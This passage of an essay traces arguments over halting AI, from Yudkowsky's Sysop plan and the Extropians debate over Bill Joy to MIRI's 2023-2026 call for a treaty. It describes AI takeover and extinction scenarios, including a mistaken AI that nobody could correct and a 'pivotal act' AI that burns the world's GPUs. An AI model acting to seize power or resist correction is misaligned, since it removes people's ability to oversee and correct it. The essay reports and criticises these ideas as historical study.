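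By 2004 Yudkowsky was less confident. He divided the problem into three tasks and called one of them "the hard part", which was to specify a stable goal that does not "automatically wipe out the human species". An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. He wrote that the question was whether humanity could make a serious effort at all. Someone who shared his hopes but kept lowering their estimate of the chance of success would at some point prefer waiting to building, even if their goals stayed the same.

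### Trusting one project with everyone's future

In the Sysop scenario everyone would get to choose whether to upload, but nobody outside the project would have a say in whether to start the AI or have a Sysop. The obvious objection is that a few programmers at a small charity had no right to decide this for six billion people. Yudkowsky already knew versions of this objection from the mailing lists, where people argued that nobody should trust a single entity with so much power and that humanity should not depend entirely on one system.

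He replied that these were factual claims, and that if they were true, a Friendly AI would recognise this and set up many independent civilisations instead of a Sysop. He also thought that groups of humans are more trustworthy than individuals only because human minds hide their own errors from themselves and other people can catch them, so an AI without that defect would not need a second AI to check it. But this assumes that the programmers have succeeded. An AI with a mistaken idea of what is good would use that same idea to judge whether to share its power, and under a Sysop nobody could correct it.

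His plans for a hard takeoff make the objection stronger. He wanted any project in the middle of one to call the institute's own specialist in Friendliness. He did not want the specialist to tell anyone else, not even him, unless society had by then become calm enough to follow events without panic. Without that calm, the public would learn of the most important decision in history only after the institute and one other project had made it.

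Coherent Extrapolated Volition was partly an answer to this. Yudkowsky listed "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" among its aims, and wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more of a vote than anyone else. He conceded that they would still choose the starting point, because somebody has to define "volition" before a machine can extrapolate it, and different definitions might lead to different final results. He complained that his critics objected only on behalf of imaginary people, such as a Dennis who thinks it fair that he own the world, and never proposed an alternative. Joy had proposed in 2000 that nobody build the machine.

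One rule in the essay also counts against the project. Yudkowsky wrote that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", so nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred is protesting. He exempted a superintelligence because it could predict Fred far better than any politician could. But the people who would switch it on are human, and at that moment they would have only their own guess about what humanity would want. If most people had heard the case for Friendly AI and still said no, whoever switched the machine on would have to ignore their refusal before the machine could take account of it.

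## What the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists show

Max More, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had time to polish their essays, but other transhumanists answered Bill Joy on the mailing lists within days, several before reading what he wrote. Their messages are good evidence of what transhumanists without an institute or a publisher thought about giving up AI, but they come only from people who chose to post that week.

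### Who wrote and who only read

A program generated the web pages in both archives from the original e-mails, the Extropians pages in 2001 and 2002 and the SL4 pages in 2013. Some messages have lost the sender's name, and readers can identify the writer only through someone's reply. A reply by Robin Hanson, for example, shows that one long attack on Joy came from Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin payment. Another message from the same week still has no known author.

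Mindplex names More, Natasha Vita-More, Yudkowsky and the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg as very active and influential on the Extropians list. Eight people wrote the 15 messages that Hanson kept from a September 1998 debate about the singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

Many others only read the lists. In *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Smith (2000) reported not being "on" the list and preferring to skim its archives. *The future doesn't need us* (pruitt, 2000) begins, "I rarely post anything".

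People who are sure of their opinion are usually the most eager to offer it. Suppose 200 people read about Joy's essay, and 50 are certain he is wrong while 150 are undecided. If one in five of the certain readers and one in fifty of the undecided write to the list, it receives ten confident attacks and three doubtful messages. A historian would find that about three-quarters of the messages reject Joy, although only a quarter of the readers do.

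Some of the argument took place elsewhere. On 14 March 2000, Max More told the list that he had not yet read Joy's essay, but that a discussion of it was starting on a private *Wired* e-mail list whose members included Joy and Stewart Brand, the Internet pioneer. Those messages are not in the Extropians archive.

Others had reasons to keep quiet. In August 2000 Yudkowsky told the list about the Turning Point Project, which he thought was the first organisation to oppose genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI together. He wondered whether technologists should now work "quietly and unobtrusively". In February 2001 somebody posted as "Name Witheld", explaining that his life was taking a "career-conscious political turn".

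### Five days in March 2000

The argument about Joy on the Extropians list began on 12 March 2000, when subscribers shared the *Washington Post* report on his essay. D. den Otter wrote that stopping progress was neither possible, short of nuking everything, nor desirable, because "nature's default death sentence is still upon us". But in the same sentence he predicted that advanced technologies would probably kill everyone sooner or later.

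After reading the essay, Finney complained that Joy described the dangers of technology but not the harms of stopping it, including the deaths of poor people if a halt ended economic growth and the danger of the universal monitoring that a halt would require. Finney also thought Joy's ideas seemed "impossible to implement".

Finney disputed the danger itself in much of his message. He answered the fear that robots would outcompete humans by citing comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit even a party who is worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Robots would have a similar reason to trade with people, but people might still earn too little to live on, and the robots might take what they wanted instead of trading.

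Finney also admitted that he had been fooled by Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. He concluded that the odds of a disaster matter as well as the stakes. This is a fair point, but Y2K is an awkward example. Little went wrong, perhaps partly because many people took the warning seriously and programmers spent years repairing old software.

Ken Clements, who admired Joy's essay, thought AI would get started somewhere whether or not anyone set out to build it, and that "no one is in control" of technology. These points concern whether a halt is feasible. He added that species come and go, and that humans would have to modify themselves to have a future in space, which would count against even a halt that everyone obeyed.

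Zero Powers, who called himself as keen on far-out technology as anybody on the list, agreed with Joy about the danger. He had read that Kurzweil gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding extinction. He compared this to a coin flip in which heads would bring immortality and unlimited wealth and tails "global sterilization", and wrote that he needed more convincing before he would vote to flip the coin.

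Robert Bradbury answered him that slowing down would also do harm. He thought hunger alone killed as many people as a full 747 crashing into a mountain every hour, and concluded that "The status quo has got to go." A full 747 carries about 400 people, so that is about 3.5 million deaths a year. But he put humanity's chance of survival at only 80 to 90 percent, and he worried most about self-evolving AI with no moral code. With six billion people alive, a 10 percent risk of extinction means 600 million expected deaths. On his figures, a year's delay would have saved lives on balance if it cut the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points, even if the new technology would have ended hunger at once.

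Bradbury did want precautions. He expected conferences like the one at Asilomar in 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Biologists had paused some of their experiments before that meeting at the request of leading colleagues, so his model for managing a dangerous technology included a short pause.

The unsigned message of 13 March goes furthest in questioning whether Joy was defending the right thing. Its writer distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of all minds that resemble human ones. Extropians would oppose a mindless grey goo (self-copying machines that consume everything) or an engineered plague, but they accepted that humanity might become entirely nonbiological, which many other people would think no better than extinction. The writer reported that Moravec went further and saw no tragedy in robots replacing humans altogether,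 because they would be our "Mind Children". The writer added that most people would not fight hard to stop their own children from pushing them off the Earth too early, so those who would fight robots needed a better justification than instinct.

The comparison of robots to children works only if the robots wait for humans to die. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but most would resist a child who tried to kill them. The message's writer claims only that opponents of AI had not yet given a good argument for preventing humanity's replacement, not that nobody should prevent it.

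Hanson compared Joy to a "grumpy grandpa" who disinherits his grandson for being too different. He pointed out that our ancestors ten thousand generations ago might have disapproved of how we live. Hanson saw little to fear if Joy's descendants gradually and voluntarily became more robotic. This answers Joy's doubt, in one passage of his essay, that people downloaded into machines would still be human. It doesn't address his main fear, that machines or germs would copy themselves out of control, because that would not be voluntary.

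Other subscribers attacked Joy without arguing against a halt. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, dismissed his essay as "pretty standard Luddite stuff", a reference to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Michael Lorrey suggested that Joy was in his dotage. Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, accused him of "sanctimonious self-aggrandizement" for comparing his warning to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. Pruitt feared that the essay would help the "statist crowd".

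At least 13 people gave a view between 12 and 16 March:

| Writer | Main point | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| den Otter | Nobody can stop progress, and people are still dying | Both |
| Yudkowsky | AI will come if humanity survives, and delay lets nanotechnology kill people first | Both |
| Finney | A halt would cost poor people's lives and seems impossible to carry out | Both |
| Clements | No one controls technology, and humans must change | Both |
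| Unnamed writer | Nonbiological successors need not be a loss | Value |
| Hanson | Joy should tolerate robotic descendants | Value |
| Bradbury | People die while others slow down | Value |
| Clark | Joy is a Luddite | Other |
| Lorrey | Joy is getting old | Other |
| Fehlinger | Joy is self-important | Other |
| pruitt | The essay will help believers in a strong state | Other |
| Powers | The odds are not good enough yet | Shares Joy's worry |
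| Smith | Most people will agree with Joy | Shares Joy's worry |

Seven of the 13 gave a reason against a halt that would apply even if everyone obeyed it, and none argued only that a halt was infeasible. This is some evidence that values mattered, but people who would have welcomed a workable halt but thought one was impossible had little reason to write.

Only four of the seven gave reasons based on transhumanist values, namely escaping death, changing human nature, or accepting nonbiological successors. Finney and Bradbury worried about the poor, as an economist with no interest in the singularity might, and Yudkowsky worried about survival.

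### Den Otter and Yudkowsky

Den Otter's first message revived an older argument, which he and Yudkowsky continued for the rest of the week in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Yudkowsky wrote that they agreed that an AI's motives were "a coinflip", since it might be nice or might wipe everyone out, and that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its code.

Yudkowsky wanted to build his Sysop, while den Otter cared first about his own survival and hoped to upload himself instead. Yudkowsky worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. He thought a ban could not prevent AI as long as humanity survived, but might delay it until nanotechnology caused a catastrophe. He would count the death of most people on Earth as a "partial loss" and the death of all life in the Solar System as a total loss.

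Den Otter said he did not want a ban, since "outlawing never stopped anything". He wanted private people and organisations to warn the scientists most likely to succeed, and their funders, that their work might wipe out the human race. He wanted to escape death as much as anyone on the list, and this was why he wanted others to hold back. A person who hopes to live for ever has a strong motive to slow AI down if he expects it to kill him before he can upload.

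Yudkowsky replied that the right action was the same whether a person was selfish, altruistic or held a third outlook that he called Externalism. If so, the choice would depend only on the odds, not on anyone's hopes or values. He had said there was a "significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out", but that people would have to face that risk sooner or later, and that facing it sooner lowered the chance that something else would destroy them first. Den Otter asked how he had arrived at odds of something like 30 percent against 0.1 percent. Without a good answer, people with different hopes could easily prefer different guesses about the odds.

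Yudkowsky had already argued this way a year before Joy's essay. In March 1999, as quoted in a message by den Otter, he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, while his most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. He wrote that without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon, "we're dead meat". He described the altruistic argument for the singularity as a supplement to this practical one.

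In January 2001, however, he told Fehlinger that ending 150,000 deaths a day was one of the singularity's primary moral drivers. The two statements are compatible, but quoting only one can make him seem motivated mostly by fear or mostly by hope. In 1999 he was trying to persuade den Otter, who cared mainly about his own survival, and in 2001 he was answering a charge that he did not care about people.

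### Joy's threats and Joy's remedies

In February 2001 subscribers discussed Joy again, and one suggested that he had "flipped his cork". Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that Joy was "perfectly right" that evil advances along with technology and that all the threats Joy mentioned were "more or less real". He objected to Joy's remedies, which he called "unworkable" and took as a sign that Joy was in permanent future shock.

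This reason is purely about feasibility, and it came from somebody who accepted nearly all of Joy's premises. But we can't tell from his one-paragraph message whether he would have wanted a workable remedy.

Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, feared that Joy would win more people by playing on their fears, and wanted transhumanists to play on "hopes and dreams". The anonymous writer "Name Witheld" told her to forget hopes and use fear. He pointed out that people would try an unworkable remedy anyway, and suggested the slogan "Luddites = Death". He also considered using encryption and digital cash to weaken central governments, but worried that this might destroy the public grants on which basic research depended.

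People who think a ban is impossible can still have good reason to campaign against one, since a failed ban may do a lot of damage. The campaign these two had in mind is therefore weaker evidence of a value reason than it looks. Atkins saw the hopes as a way to persuade others, which suggests that she felt them herself, but we can't tell how much they influenced her own opinion.

Two months later, Finney's *Relinquish JXTA* (2001) made fun of Joy for releasing a new system that helped programs on different computers work together. Finney could find nothing in the system to support relinquishment. By then he treated the proposal as a joke, describing it as meditating "to achieve inner peace" instead of developing technology.

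### Regulation or nothing on SL4

Subscribers to SL4 received the same *Washington Post* report. When asked how he personally would stop the dangerous technologies, Joy had told the reporter that he was "trailing off", so subscribers who had read only this report had no plan to consider. Greg A, who ran a software company, replied three weeks later. He wanted to use his firm's automation technology to extend human control of the universe, while restraining its growth enough to keep "our essential humanity". He did not discuss a halt, and his reply was partly an advertisement, so it is weak evidence of what SL4 members thought.

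A message of May 2003 says much more. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was arguing with the Singularity Institute about how to make AI safe. He listed three policies:

1. Prohibit AI, as Joy had advocated.
2. Allow it without regulation, which he said the institute and most members of SL4 favored.
3. Allow it and regulate it, which he favored himself.

Hibbard was criticising the people he described and did not count them, so "most members" is his impression. He was right about the institute, since Yudkowsky had rejected regulation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* two years earlier.

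Hibbard called prohibition "technically impossible and politically unlikely". He argued that people would want a technology that created wealth and freed them from work, and that only an end to technological progress everywhere could prevent outlaws from building AI. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but he still did not consider a ban. He and the institute agreed that a ban was not feasible.

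His defence of regulation weakens that verdict. He answered the objection that regulation would only hold back honest projects by arguing that secret ones would suffer more, because they would have to hide their large computers, skilled staff and network access. Secret projects would face the same difficulties under a ban. He was probably right that these difficulties could not last as computers improved, but his argument gives some support to a temporary halt.

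The disagreement over regulation depended a good deal on how fast people expected AI to advance. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give the public time to notice and politicians time to act. His message also quotes Ben Goertzel, who said that government regulation and peer review could help only if AI advanced gradually. Many on SL4 expected a hard takeoff, and so thought any rule that waited for a warning would come too late.

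The lists also shared readers. In June 2006 Hibbard sent one message to SL4, to the Extropians' later chat list and to the World Transhumanist Association's list. When the same view appeared on two of these lists, some of the same people may well have been posting it.

### The institute's case against relinquishment

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives the fullest statement of the institute's view of Joy. In it, Yudkowsky distinguished technologies such as cloning, which a society can keep rare, from "catalytic" ones such as AI and nanotechnology. To relinquish a catalytic technology, people would have to keep anyone from developing it even once, and he saw no possible way to do this.

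His first argument concerned the word "we", which Joy used constantly. He wrote that humanity lacks the unity to decide anything as "we". If it had that unity, it could end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy, "and a lot more easily, too". The most he could imagine was a policy against AI in the United States and most other countries.

The comparison with hunger is weaker than it sounds. Ending hunger requires millions of people to keep working and paying, while halting AI only requires that those who can build it don't. As long as few groups can, a halt may be easier.

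His second argument was that the number of groups would not stay small. Computing power would keep growing during a ban, putting AI within reach of disobedient countries, then factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". He suggested that anyone who wanted to stop the growth of computing power as well should first, as a test case, get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

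If he was right, a ban would weaken every year, but it could still be useful in the early years. A quarter of a century later, the most capable AI systems still need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a project in a basement.

The third argument was that a failed ban favours the careless. Yudkowsky considered two degrees of failure:

- *The campaign spreads fear but does not change the law.* The idea that AI is evil makes it harder to interest researchers in Friendly AI.
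- *The campaign wins bans in some countries.* Research on Friendliness loses its academic audience, AI projects disappear from public view, and the advantage passes to groups less likely to care about safety. Computing power keeps growing while careful AI work slows down.

He accepted that relinquishment would make sense if delaying an "evil" technology by a few years was worth letting a disobedient state or faction develop it first. This states the choice fairly but leaves out what people might do with the extra years. He thought people would gain little from them, because more computing power would not make Friendliness any easier. But researchers can also use time to think, and in 2001 hardly anyone had started on the problem.

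He rejected regulation for a different reason. He argued that an inspector can check that a self-copying molecular machine encrypts its blueprint, but not that programmers have been honest with themselves about an AI's goals. He compared a rule requiring such honesty to a law requiring modular code, under which programmers who did not understand modularity would write code that only looked modular. He expected Congress to demand unbreakable built-in laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such laws would not work.

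Instead of relinquishment and regulation, he recommended "selective support", which means picking the technology you like and accelerating it. A ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough political power, whereas each extra supporter of a technology helps a little. The institute was following this strategy by running its own AI project and urging other projects to adopt Friendly AI.

The arguments about "we" and computing power do not by themselves justify this advice, because someone can believe that AI is unstoppable and still not want to hasten it. Yudkowsky's case for acceleration also depended on his claims that nanotechnology was the greater danger and that Friendly AI was best built early. The phrase "the technology you like" also makes hopes relevant, since people choose what to accelerate partly by what they want from it.

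Yudkowsky gave a psychological explanation for the popularity of relinquishment. He wrote that when people hear of a threat, they run the other way, "even if it kills them", although a small change of course would be safer. He thought they also need to feel in control, and will meddle with a process just to relieve the tension. Because they flinch from the technology, they come to need to believe that somebody can stop it. He expected that they would not plan for a ban failing, or care if their efforts helped unfriendly AI.

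Yudkowsky did not apply this kind of explanation to his own side. A person who longs for the end of death may come to need to believe that nobody can stop AI, and would then find the arguments about "we" and computing power more convincing than they are. Nothing in the chapter shows that this happened to Yudkowsky, and he offered no evidence that the opposite happened to Joy. Even if it had, that would not settle whether either man's beliefs were true.

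The section on relinquishment does not mention the end of ageing or any other part of the utopia that the paper describes just before the policy chapter. He may have left these hopes out because he thought they were irrelevant, or because he thought an argument about safety would more easily persuade readers worried by Joy. In June 2006 he said he could not offhand think of any positive proposal in the paper that he would still call correct, but he was discussing how to design an AI and did not mention relinquishment. The 2001 section also never considers a ban that works, so we cannot infer from it whether he would have accepted a reliable 30-year halt while researchers learned how to make AI Friendly.

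## MIRI's call for a halt from 2023

As late as 2022, Yudkowsky was still writing that humanity could not simply decide not to build powerful AI. In March 2023 he asked governments to stop the training of such AI everywhere and indefinitely. He had left this kind of halt out of his argument in 2001. He now thought people might need at least 30 years to learn how to make a superintelligence safe. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, took up the same aim that year.

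### Two essays from 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced online that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes this as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke, but Yudkowsky endorsed a comment that limited the joke to the title and the last answer, and he meant the rest. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its builders want, but that people should still try to improve their tiny odds of survival because that was the dignified thing to do.

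He did not think persuading people was the main difficulty. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky explained why that June in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He argued that powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Even if all the big developers held back, he wrote, weaker ones would eventually catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

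He did not expect governments to bring that about. Instead, he thought the first group with a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everybody else, which he called a "pivotal act". His example was an AI that burned all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He said he did not recommend this and was using it only to show roughly how much power the task needed. Such an AI would have been a much reduced Sysop, since it would enforce a ban on rival AIs without arranging a utopia.

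He had also lowered his standard for success. In 2001 he had wanted the best world that physics and individual rights would allow, but now he would settle for an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### The article in *TIME*

In late March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME*, wrote that this would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to its abilities in 2023, and he thought that making it safe could easily take half as long. He also thought that researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because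 a failure would kill everyone.

He asked governments to do four things:

- Shut down the large computer clusters and all large training runs, including their own and their armies'.
- Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms improve.
- Track every GPU that manufacturers sell.
- Be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

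These demands fit the exception he had allowed nine months earlier. Tracking would deal with the spread of chips, and a falling cap would make up for better algorithms. He had changed his mind about what other people might agree to, though he had no new answer to the technical problem. Friends had told him that when outsiders first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say perhaps nobody should build AGI. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Soon afterwards he said he had assumed the idea had no popular support, and that it seemed foolish not even to try.

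The old transhumanist hopes appear once in his proposal. If he could write any law he liked, he might exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, without text from the Internet, and never to the point where they started talking or planning. During the halt, such systems might have produced some of the cures transhumanists wanted. But he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

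In January 2001 he had given the world's 150,000 deaths a day as a main reason for wanting the singularity. At today's rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year halt. However, if a superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, building it at once would be expected to save only a twentieth of them, or about 93 million. The halt would save lives on balance if it cut that risk by a little more than one percentage point.

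The airstrikes drew most of the criticism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wrote that the plan made sense for someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20 percent, because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so their responses are poor evidence of what China or Russia would do. The plan is much less dangerous if China and the United States both sign the treaty, because they would then threaten smaller countries together rather than each other.

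### Policy before research at MIRI

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute had pursued three objectives since 2023: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that agreement, and research. He expected policy and communication to take priority over research.

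Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. The first was that MIRI had less hope of a technical solution in time. Nate Soares, who led the institute before him, had reported in December 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-4 and its predecessor then turned out better than some of the staff expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI within nine years.

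The second reason was that MIRI had more hope of a political solution. The *TIME* article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, had publicly warned of the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was.

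Bourgon wrote that such a treaty had been so obviously difficult to make and enforce that, until recently, the institute had placed much more hope in using a safe AI to stop others from building dangerous ones. Both of his reasons are therefore about feasibility. He called treaty efforts "very unlikely to save us", though better than any other plan he knew of. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of a technical solution falls from 10 percent to 1, and the chance of a treaty rises from 1 percent to 3, the treaty becomes the better plan even though humanity's prospects have become worse.

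If governments would not agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the laws and technical means that would let them shut down AI development later. He also published the dissent of a colleague who thought that MIRI's advantage still lay in research, and that evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

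MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the aim as an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI for "a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward.

### The book and the position in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would kill everybody. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, but he and Soares wrote in the book that humanity "could still decide not to build" superintelligence.

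Yudkowsky also gave up his old preference for careful developers. In 2001 he had feared that a ban would give careless groups an advantage, and had recommended supporting the technology one likes. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he now thought OpenAI's managers were noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but he wanted the law to shut down all the companies.

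Some of the book's supporters did not accept its central claim. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, includes an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but thought the proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

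In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky (2026) again called for a worldwide law against making AI more capable in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He pointed to a draft treaty on MIRI's website. By his summary, countries would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and use them only under international supervision. He condemned attacks on individuals, partly because they could not work. He wrote that closing 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, slightly later.

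In 2001 he already thought that a partial ban achieves little, and he concluded that people should not campaign for one. By 2026 he had concluded that they should campaign for a complete ban, because his opinion of governments had changed. He had told supporters of an American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily, and they later added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar laws. This astonished him, and he admitted that politicians were sometimes more sensible than "angry libertarian literature had led me to believe". His earlier certainty that a halt was infeasible may therefore have come partly from the politics of the circle in which he grew up.

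In 2001 he had told believers in a ban to get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons first, as a test. In 2026 he cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, because treaties had greatly slowed their spread without a world dictatorship. The two statements are compatible, since slowing the spread of a weapon is much easier than abolishing it. But the precedent does not fully support his case, because nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and by his own reasoning one superintelligence would be too many.

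He also did not explain how to get the treaty passed. In a reply on the same forum, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, another member asked how readers who thought electoral politics was pointless expected such rules to come about without a political movement.

### What would lift the halt

MIRI has never asked for a permanent ban. In a footnote to the strategy update, Bourgon wrote that the institute would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. This is close to Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation is a catastrophe because of the size of the future it gives up. Bourgon also wrote in the update that safely getting through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI would lead to unprecedented prosperity.

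The institute's proposal is therefore a conditional halt, in which nobody may build smarter-than-human AI until people have met two conditions:

1. They understand such systems far better than they do now, and have good grounds for their confidence.
2. They can keep the systems out of the hands of malicious or careless people.

Solving the alignment problem would satisfy only the first condition. A safe design would not be enough if a thief could copy the system and give it other goals.

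Nobody has a test for either condition, and Bourgon admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to go ahead. He mentioned Soares's proposal that researchers give up building AGI from scratch and instead make people more intelligent, by enhancing their brains or uploading them. This would largely avoid the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that humans at their present level should not even attempt alignment. On their plan, governments would stop the AI companies, researchers would learn to enhance human intelligence, and the enhanced people would then work out how to build superintelligence safely. Others at MIRI differed in how hopeful they were about this plan.

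Transhumanism had thus become part of the plan as well as the goal. This also reversed the order Yudkowsky had defended on the Extropians list in March 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to come first and den Otter wanted to upload himself before anyone built one.

Bourgon thought that enhancement carried far lower risks than AGI and had clearer criteria for success. The second claim is only partly right. Researchers can easily check whether a treatment helps someone solve harder problems. But when enhanced researchers announce that they have solved alignment, ordinary regulators will have to decide whether to believe people cleverer than themselves. It will therefore still be hard to judge when to lift the halt, though regulators may have better reasons to trust an enhanced human than a machine.

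One reader of the update thought that even kind uploaded humans with superhuman abilities could destroy everyone by accident if they acted for what felt to them like millions of years. Another suggested uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly, so that none gained too much power over the rest. A third thought that serious enhancement was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. If so, the halt would have to last for much of a century. Most people now alive would die before it ended, and such a plan could not have saved Yudkowsky's grandparents, whose deaths he had feared in 2001.

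### Torres's objections

After Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, somebody asked him how many people could be "allowed to die" to prevent AGI. According to Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* (2023), he replied that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population with a food supply, because then there would still be a chance of "reaching the stars someday". The philosopher Émile Torres cautiously estimated such a population at 40,000 and concluded that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for a utopia.

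Torres also reported that Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone anyway if people built it under anything like present conditions. That expectation only partly explains his answer. Someone who put the risk at 95 percent and cared only about people now alive would accept the deaths of up to 95 percent of them, leaving about 400 million survivors. Accepting as few as 40,000 survivors requires also valuing the generations that would follow.

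In a 2025 review of the book in Truthdig, Torres objected that Yudkowsky and Soares want to postpone superintelligence, not forgo it, and that casual readers would never guess this from the title. Torres quoted a 2024 MIRI report in favour of humanity building smarter-than-human systems, "but only once we know how to do so safely". This agrees with Bourgon's footnote, so Torres is right about the postponement. But Torres also wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a halt of "a very long time" and a programme of human enhancement before anyone tries to build it.

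The accusation of secrecy is partly fair. MIRI published its hopes under its own name, but in footnotes that few readers of a bestseller will see. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky named no condition for ending the ban. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist could support his treaty without knowing that its best-known advocate intends it to be temporary. But people can want the same halt for different reasons. Shanahan did not need to share the authors' hopes, or even their fears, to take their proposals seriously.

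Torres's most serious objection was that even a superintelligence under perfect control would end our species. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, can count posthuman descendants as humanity, so *Homo sapiens* could die out without him calling it extinction. Torres quoted several of Yudkowsky's remarks. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind a better organism replacing him, only a worse one. He told another interviewer that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he denied that anyone faced this choice. He also suggested that people might clear all the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park.

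The best reply is that Torres treats a change people could refuse as one forced on them. In one of the passages Torres quoted, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting existing people accept eternal youth and refuse any upgrade to their brains, and under his 2001 plan those who stayed behind would keep the Earth and their rights. If people may refuse, a safe superintelligence does not have to end the species.

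This reply works better for adults than for their children. In the same passage, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared it to deliberately having a severely disabled child. If parents came to agree with him, or a law forced them to stop having ordinary children, no more ordinary humans would be born. Torres fears this outcome, even though nobody would have been killed and some people would call it progress.

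Torres wanted a permanent ban instead, and doubted that anyone could ever control a superintelligence. The review quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compared a guarantee of safety for a program that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because a well-tested law forbids it, but nobody has established such a law about the goals of machines. Yudkowsky's opposite belief is just as unproven. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

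If Torres is right that control is impossible, and people judge MIRI's conditions correctly, the conditions will never be met and the halt will never end. MIRI's halt differs from a permanent ban only if somebody solves the control problem or wrongly believes they have. A permanent ban protects people better against that mistake, though a later government could make the same mistake and repeal the ban. A permanent ban would also deny people the cures if control is possible after all.

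MIRI's conditions do not cover the fear that people might build a safe superintelligence and use it to replace ordinary humans. Both concern safety, and neither requires asking the public whether it wants a posthuman future. One reader of the strategy update proposed that the pause should also last until there was a global consensus to proceed and people had democratically accepted the remaining risk.

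## The cost of delay in arguments against a pause since 2023

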